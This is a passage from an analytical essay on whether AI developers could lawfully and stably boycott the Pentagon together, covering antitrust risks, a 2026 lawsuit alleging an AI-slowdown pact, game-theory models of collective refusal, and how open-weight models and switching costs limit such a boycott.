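| Agreement among competitors | No | Yes, on the wording | Yes, on whether to sell |
| Likely test | None | Rule of reason | Per se rule, or rule of reason at best |
| What would make it safer | Written reasons that do not mention rivals | Open membership and freedom to sell without the terms | A law or government order requiring the limits |
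| What would make it riskier | Private talks about the customer | A duty to use the terms | Any financial gain for the participants |

Whether the companies gained financially would probably matter most. Although they would be turning down revenue, a joint pledge could still benefit them. Anthropic risked losing its Pentagon business in February because rivals accepted looser terms. A pledge would have protected that business from competition, and a judge could describe it as a way for Anthropic to keep its contract. The companies' case would be even weaker if they had discussed prices, or if the pledge had let them charge more for supervised use.

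A joint pledge would be easier to defend if the companies had nothing to gain from it. The drug makers earned almost nothing from executions, so an agreement among them would have looked much more like a protest than a cartel. AI companies could come closer to that position by giving up all military sales, but they would then be withholding far more from the government than Anthropic ever wanted to.

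Pressuring companies that refuse to join would also change the legal analysis. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft had agreed to deny xAI computing power until it adopted the red lines, they would have been boycotting a competitor, the kind of conduct the per se rule against group boycotts was meant to prohibit.

OpenAI was reportedly reluctant to discuss the Pentagon's terms with Anthropic. That was a sensible precaution, since two sellers who compare a buyer's offers while both are negotiating with it are close to fixing terms. But antitrust law would have allowed them to ask Congress together to ban the disputed uses.

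European law would not make a joint pledge much safer. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements, so competitors who privately share their plans and then act on them can break the law without promising each other anything. Companies may defend an agreement by showing that it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, and restricts competition no more than necessary. A 2023 regulation exempts many joint research projects on this basis. A joint refusal to supply a defense ministry would not fit these conditions well, because the benefit would go to people under surveillance rather than to the buyer. Fines can reach 10 percent of a company's worldwide sales.

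### Lawsuits over advertising, climate and the pace of AI

American plaintiffs and officials now readily use antitrust law against refusals that have a social purpose. In 2024, Elon Musk's social network, X, sued an advertisers' federation and several of its members, alleging that they had conspired to withhold advertising from it. That year, Texas and other states accused three large asset managers of using their shares in coal companies to reduce coal output to meet climate goals. The Justice Department and the FTC supported the states in 2025. That same year, the FTC approved a merger of two advertising companies only after they agreed not to join others in steering advertisements away from publishers because of the publishers' politics.

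Orrick argues that judges should be more lenient with buyers who boycott, because buyers usually have no reason to care whether others join them. An advertiser that thinks a website harms its brand will leave regardless of what its competitors do. Sellers often do care whether others join, because a rival can take the business they turn down. The same reasoning supports more suspicion of AI companies, which are sellers.

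Musk's AI company was on the other side of a similar suit in September 2026. Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California, on behalf of themselves and other subscribers. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the development of AI, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), most of the alleged agreement took place in public on September 12, when Amodei published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown and Altman, Musk and Hassabis each responded favorably. The complaint also cites a July statement, signed by senior employees of several AI companies, about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow."

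The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation. They object only to competitors who "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous," a phrase quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Their objection is close to what the Supreme Court told the engineers in 1978.

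The suit's weak point is proving an agreement. Three executives praised a proposal, but they did not necessarily promise to carry it out, and none of their statements quoted in the press sets a date or a limit. Amodei wrote in his essay that the government should "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint uses both remarks. Amodei's remark could show that he knew coordination was legally risky, but it also suggests that he thought the companies had not yet started coordinating. Altman's could help the plaintiffs more, unless he meant only that OpenAI would go ahead with its own safety work.

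The suit matters for boycotts because the February dispute followed a similar pattern. If OpenAI had turned down the Pentagon's contract, a plaintiff could have based a complaint solely on Amodei's and Altman's statements about their red lines. OpenAI would probably have won, but only after paying lawyers and possibly handing over its executives' private messages.

### The debate over waivers

Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, but the AI companies may have asked for more. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that they approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies have questioned whether an exemption would strengthen the largest developers,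 according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

Antitrust officials of both parties were also skeptical of an exemption, according to remarks collected in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, said legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, offered to meet with any AI company that had a concern. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law already lets rivals cooperate on safety or whether the agencies should give clearer guidance.

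Companies have had less federal guidance on cooperating with competitors since December 2024, when the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew the guidelines they had published in 2000. The agencies began a public inquiry in February 2026 into what should replace them, according to Madhavi Singh's writing on an Anthropic-led security consortium. Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would sue over a proposed plan. During the pandemic, the department used this procedure to clear cooperation among medical suppliers quickly.

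These proposals would do little to protect a boycott. The usual model is a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about exchanging technical information on cyberattacks but did not cover agreements on what to sell or when. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds only partial protection in existing law even for a coordinated slowdown. Felstead suggests amending the research act to allow temporary pauses in development for safety reasons. Congress could extend such an exception to contract terms for military AI, but a Congress willing to do that could instead ban the uses companies object to, which would make a boycott unnecessary.

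### A customer that can prosecute

A company that joins a boycott of the federal government is refusing to supply a customer that also enforces antitrust law. The FTC can order it to stop, as it did the trial lawyers. The Justice Department can bring criminal charges, and individuals face up to ten years in prison, while companies can be fined $100 million or more. The government can also sue as a buyer, and since 1990 it has been able to claim three times what an illegal agreement cost it. A judge could include the price of replacing Claude in a hurry. State attorneys general can sue over purchases by their own agencies, so New York could have sued the gun makers if it had found an agreement among them.

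The same officials can also decide to do nothing. When technology companies left Russia in 2022, Microsoft said publicly that it was coordinating with the American government, which had no wish to punish companies for acting together. In the Pentagon dispute, by contrast, the Justice Department was defending Anthropic's blacklisting in court by March 2026. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had wanted official assurance that they could refuse the Pentagon together, they would have had to ask that same department for it.

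## Why suppliers break ranks

A joint refusal can fail even if antitrust law doesn't stop it, because each company in it may earn more by selling. Suppose four equally good suppliers can each meet a government's whole need for a product, and the government will pay $400 million for it. The suppliers want the government to accept limits on how it uses the product.

If all four suppliers refuse to sell without the limits, the government accepts them. The suppliers split the work and earn 100 each, or 400 in total. The limits are worth another 60 to each supplier, because they help it avoid scandals and keep employees who would have quit, so each gains 160. If any supplier signs without the limits, the government has all it needs and concedes nothing. The companies that sign share the 400, and each company that refuses loses 50 in wasted preparation and other government business.

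One supplier's result depends on how many of its three rivals sign:

| Rivals that sign | It refuses | It signs | It signs, with a penalty of 250 for signing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 400 | 150 |
| One | −50 | 200 | 200 |
| Two | −50 | 133 | 133 |
| Three | −50 | 100 | 100 |

Without a penalty, signing earns more in every row. If its rivals all refuse, a supplier earns 400 by signing and 160 by refusing. If they all sign, it earns 100 by signing and loses 50 by refusing. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which all four sign and earn 100 each, although they would have earned 160 each if all had refused.

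The last column adds the penalty. A supplier that signs alone loses 250 because employees quit and customers leave. It now earns 150, 10 less than it would by refusing, so no supplier gains by defecting when the other three refuse. The penalty applies only to a lone signer, on the assumption that two or more can share the blame. Universal signing is therefore also stable, since a supplier that refuses while its rivals sign loses 50 instead of earning 100. This kind of game is called a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

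Without the penalty, knowing what rivals will do doesn't change a supplier's best choice. If it learns for certain that the other three will refuse, it can sign and take the whole 400. With the penalty, the same information makes refusing the better choice. Google and OpenAI employees wrote that the Pentagon's strategy depended on companies not knowing where the others stood. They were implicitly assuming that a company would suffer for signing alone.

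Even with the penalty, the supplier has to be very sure of its rivals. Refusing leaves it 10 better off than signing if all its rivals also refuse, but 250 worse off if one of them signs. Refusing therefore makes sense only if all three rivals refusing is more than 25 times as likely as a defection. The supplier would need to be about 96 percent confident that all three will refuse, or nearly 99 percent confident in each.

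Nobody could have been that sure in February 2026. On the day of Anthropic's deadline, Altman said publicly that he shared its red lines, but Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had already agreed to "lawful" use of their tools. Suppliers would have needed less confidence in each other if the penalty for signing alone had been heavier. With a penalty of 350, about 70 percent would be enough.

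### Whether signing was commercially rational

Whether a company should sign depends on the size of the penalty and who bears it. Two days before the deadline, Just Security's *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety* gave both sides of the argument. Defense contracts are large and stable, and they bring political goodwill. The Pentagon was courting competitors to take over Anthropic's privileged position on classified networks. An executive could also reason that if the Pentagon was going to use AI anyway, it might as well use his company's.

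The article, published by Just Security, an online forum on law and national security, calls this reasoning flawed for three reasons. Companies that drop their safety commitments for a big enough customer lose credibility when they claim they can govern themselves. A promise of "lawful" use is vague, and the supplier has no practical way to verify it inside classified systems. Companies that enable serious harm can also face consequences years later, as Facebook did after its part in the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. The article concludes that the leading companies should refuse together, because the small number of frontier models gives them leverage only if they act collectively.

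Most of these costs would fall on every company that signs, however many there are. If that is right, the companies hardly need to coordinate. If each signer in the example loses 250 regardless of the others, two signers would each end up with −50, the same as a refuser, and three or four would each end up with less, so refusing would never be the worse choice.

The evidence from 2026 suggests that suppliers that sign later face milder consequences. OpenAI signed on the night of Anthropic's deadline and had to rewrite its surveillance terms within days. When Google signed two months later, it could describe lawful use as the industry's consensus. The harms discussed in Just Security could still seriously damage all the signers, but an executive comparing contracts this quarter will probably give little weight to a scandal that may never become public.

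A company that signs first can also reduce its own penalty by persuading angry customers and employees that it won good safety terms. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, recounts how OpenAI claimed to have won all of Anthropic's safety terms and more. OpenAI said that if the government broke them, it could terminate the contract, but "we don't expect that to happen." The writer found this baffling. In the example, though, a lone signer's payoff is only 10 below the reward for refusing, so it needs to persuade just a few of those customers and employees.

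Refusing can also be profitable. In *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that the best models perform so similarly that reputation matters a lot, and that looking like the moral supplier was quite possibly worth the lost contracts to Anthropic. They call its stance "primarily posturing." In the example, a company that refused would do better than signing alongside three rivals only if its reputation brought in more than 150. But no company would stand out if all four refused, so reputation can sustain one company's refusal much better than it can sustain a boycott.

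### Employees, customers and later contracts

Employees can penalize a company for breaking ranks only if losing them would hurt it. *Pentagon AI Integration and Anthropic*, a paper from the British research institute BISI, describes large revolts as unlikely because developing frontier AI depends so heavily on capital that individual employees have less leverage. Google's employees had enough leverage in 2018 to end the company's work on Project Maven, but they could not stop a much broader contract in 2026.

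Customers can reward or punish a supplier that refuses. Some consumers moved to Claude in protest at the Pentagon, but customers with defense contracts had an incentive to leave. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* cites the investor Alexander Harstrick of J2 Ventures, who said that ten of his firm's companies had stopped using Claude for defense work and were replacing it. Losing such customers makes the refuser's loss in the example larger than 50, so a supplier has to be even more confident that its rivals will also refuse before it holds out.

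Repeated dealings can hold a boycott together even without a penalty for defecting. Suppose the government buys every year, and the suppliers all refuse until one of them signs, after which they all sell freely. The supplier that signs first earns 400 instead of 160 in the first year, a gain of 240, but earns 100 instead of 160 in every later year. Losing 60 a year wipes out the gain after four more years. Since later money is worth less, the boycott holds if each supplier values a dollar next year at 80 cents or more today.

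A stable company that was sure to survive would easily meet that condition, but a supplier also has to allow for the chance that it will have nothing worth selling by then. A developer that sees a one-in-four chance each year of ceasing to be competitive values next year's contract at no more than 75 cents on the dollar, so it should take the 400 now. The lead in AI changes too quickly for many developers to feel safe. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a widely used index, and described this as the frontier changing hands "again."

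### How a government can break a boycott

A government can cheaply break a boycott like the one in the example. Even with the penalty of 250, a supplier gains only 10 more by joining a universal refusal than by signing alone, so the government could offer one supplier 11 more than the standard price or threaten every refuser with a loss of 11.

A threat to blacklist all four suppliers at once is hard to believe, because the government would have nobody left to buy from. A threat against one works much better, especially once another has agreed to sell. The Pentagon gave Anthropic its ultimatum after xAI had accepted lawful use. It could still have tried to compel all the companies under the Defense Production Act, which does not require a substitute supplier.

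Adding suppliers also weakens a boycott. If eight companies could each meet the whole need, an equal share of the work would be worth 50, and each company would gain 110 if all of them refused. A lone signer would still earn 150 after the penalty, so each would do better by signing, whatever the others did. The Pentagon's May 2026 agreements with eight companies added suppliers, though not all eight make frontier models.

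A government that supports a boycott can make it stable by banning the sales, as the United States did in 1978 with computers for the South African police.

### Pledges that bind only if everyone joins

Economists have studied a similar problem with public goods, such as a bridge that everyone can use whether or not they helped pay for it. Each resident would like the others to pay. One solution is an assurance contract, in which people pledge money but pay only if the pledges reach a target. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018) credits the idea to Dybvig and Spatt (1983) and describes a period when people can make and withdraw pledges. Until the total reaches the target, a pledge costs nothing, so everyone may as well make one.

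The four suppliers could use the same device. Each would promise to refuse to sell, on condition that all four make the promise. If one does not promise, all four sell and earn 100 each, as they would have without the pledge. If all four promise, each gains 160. A supplier therefore never does worse by promising, even without the penalty for signing alone. But once the pledge takes effect, selling alone would bring in 240 more than refusing, so breaking the promise must cost more than that. A binding promise of this kind among competitors is also the kind most likely to violate American antitrust law.

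A pledge can still fail through apathy, because a supplier that expects the others to hold out gains nothing by signing. A 2014 article in the *Journal of Public Economics*, cited in *Designing Refund Bonus Schemes for Provision Point Mechanism in Civic Crowdfunding* (2018), proposed paying people who pledged a bonus if the project misses its target. Suppose residents want a bridge that costs 100 and is worth 150 to them in total. If their pledges fall short, they get their money back and split a bonus fund in proportion to their pledges. Pledging more earns a bigger share of the fund, so pledges rise until they reach the target.

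*Referral-Embedded Provision Point Mechanisms for Crowdfunding of Public Projects* (2016) gives the result as a theorem. If the bonus fund is no larger than the bridge's surplus value, which is 50 here, the only stable outcomes are those in which pledges exactly meet the target. With a larger fund, no outcome is stable, because someone would always rather collect the bonus than have the bridge. The theorem also limits each resident's pledge. If the fund is 25, nobody pledges more than 80 percent of what the bridge is worth to them, because above that they would do better to let the project fail.

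Even a small bonus would be enough to get all four suppliers to sign. If a foundation promised 10 to every company that signed a pledge that then failed, a company that signed would earn 110 if any other company refused and 160 if none did, compared with 100 in either case if it didn't sign. The pledge would succeed, so the foundation would never have to pay.

Real boycotts differ from these models in two ways that make them harder to organize. The first is that a boycott can often have some effect without reaching its target, whereas a bridge is close to all-or-nothing. An earlier proposal by the economist Alex Tabarrok relies on a public good that is worth nothing below the target and its full value above it. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* argues that if the value rises smoothly instead, people will pledge too little whatever assurance they get. If the Pentagon's options get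 gradually worse as more companies refuse, each company can reason that the boycott will do almost as well without it.

A boycott also differs from a pledge drive, which returns everyone's money if it fails, because a company cannot undo a public refusal. Anthropic refused before it knew what its rivals would do. Its rivals signed, and the government blacklisted Anthropic.

### The limit set by substitutes

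Even if a boycott holds, the government loses only the difference in value between the best product the suppliers withhold and the best one still available, plus the cost of switching. If the withheld product is worth 400 to the government, the best substitute is worth 370 and switching costs 20, the government loses 50. It will not accept limits that reduce the product's value to it by more than 50. The worked example assumed that the government gives in when all four suppliers refuse, which is true only if the products it can get elsewhere are much worse.

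When Anthropic refused, rival models were about as good as its own on general tests. On an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex 156 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157. All three came out in February 2026, and the differences were well within the margin of error. Grok 4, which xAI had released the previous July, scored 147. Epoch compares a gap of that size to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

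On these figures, Anthropic's refusal alone did the Pentagon almost no harm beyond the cost of switching. A joint refusal by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have set its progress back several months, though a newer Grok would have narrowed the gap.

The leading models were still closely matched in November 2026. The website Arena asks users to choose between two anonymous answers and turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site ITHome, lists the top ten models in the week to November 22 with scores between 1501 and 1527, and models from Google, Meta and Anthropic are mixed together. By the usual chess formula, users would prefer the first model to the tenth only about 54 percent of the time. The votes measure taste more than ability, but such a small gap gives a government little reason to fear losing any one supplier.

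### Open-weight models as a way around a boycott

Even if every leading American developer refused to supply a government, it could still run open-weight models, which their makers cannot switch off or take back. Schneier on Security notes that the Pentagon had deployed dozens of them by March 2026. Users can also remove the safeguards that developers train into these models, so neither a contract nor a trained refusal would reliably enforce a developer's limits on their use.

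Most estimates put the best open-weight models a few months behind:

- Epoch AI found an average gap of four months between January 2026 and the date of its analysis.
- Mozilla, the nonprofit that makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, estimated 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.
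- The British government's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, as The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports.

Public tests may overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on those with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on those with private ones. This may be because some developers train their models on material close to the public questions.

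The best open-weight models are also nearly all Chinese. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* quotes people whose organizations could not use them for branding or compliance reasons. In July 2026, the White House hinted at banning American companies from using Chinese models, according to *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* on the Japanese technology site @IT. The Pentagon seems very unlikely to rely on one for classified work.

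American open-weight models are therefore the more useful comparison for the Pentagon. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates each open model's lag as the time since a publicly available proprietary model first reached its score. On December 3, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind, matching Claude Fable 5 from June.

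An American government cut off by every developer of proprietary models could thus have used Ergo, which outscored every model that was on public sale when Anthropic refused in February. But armies care about what their rivals have, and a Pentagon limited to American open-weight models would have been about three months behind a model that China's army could download for free. The gap could also grow during a long boycott if American companies stopped releasing new open-weight models. Meta has already moved from the open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark, according to @IT.

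The largest open models need a lot of hardware. Mozilla's recommended setup for Kimi K3, an earlier version, uses at least 64 AI chips. Tom's Hardware reports that the best open model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the leader on one index, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 below. These limits hardly matter for the Pentagon's data centers, but they do for a unit that wants to run a model on its own equipment. The Pentagon would also depend on chip makers and cloud companies, though none of those it cleared in May had refused.

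### What switching cost the Pentagon

In March 2026, staff and contractors told Reuters that the Pentagon's switch away from Claude after Anthropic's refusal would be slow, in a report republished by Air Force Times (2026). Joe Saunders, the chief executive of a government contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven because it relied on prompts and automated steps written with Claude. Some employees had gone back to searching data by hand in Excel. Others were stalling, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay in the hope of a settlement.

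Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that month that it would take more than a month just to begin moving operations in Iran off Claude (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). By September 10, Emil Michael said the move was about 90 percent complete and that all the Maven work had switched months earlier (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

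The Pentagon announced on October 5 that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, more than a month after its own deadline. A BBC report, republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, casts doubt on Michael's account. Several people familiar with the work said the military was still using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, and that Claude was embedded in Maven. Lauren Kahn, a former defense official, told the BBC that the delay showed such tools were "not just plug and play."

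The switch took just over seven months, less time than Saunders had feared. The Pentagon kept using Claude while it prepared the replacements, so it apparently had no gap in service. The refusal caused it a great deal of work and expense but little loss of capability.

It is less clear whether the replacements are as good. Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either, but he had led the negotiations against Anthropic. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems, and blamed the difference on the Pentagon's own AI platform, which did not let users build agents or connect the models to their email.

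Michael had warned Hegseth about relying on a single supplier, and Fortune (2026) quotes him as calling this a "whoa moment" for the Pentagon's leaders. By September, he was calling that reliance a mistake regardless of the dispute and saying the priority was to have several models. Each additional model the Pentagon certifies and builds into its software makes the next switch easier, so a company that refuses alone will have less bargaining power than Anthropic had.
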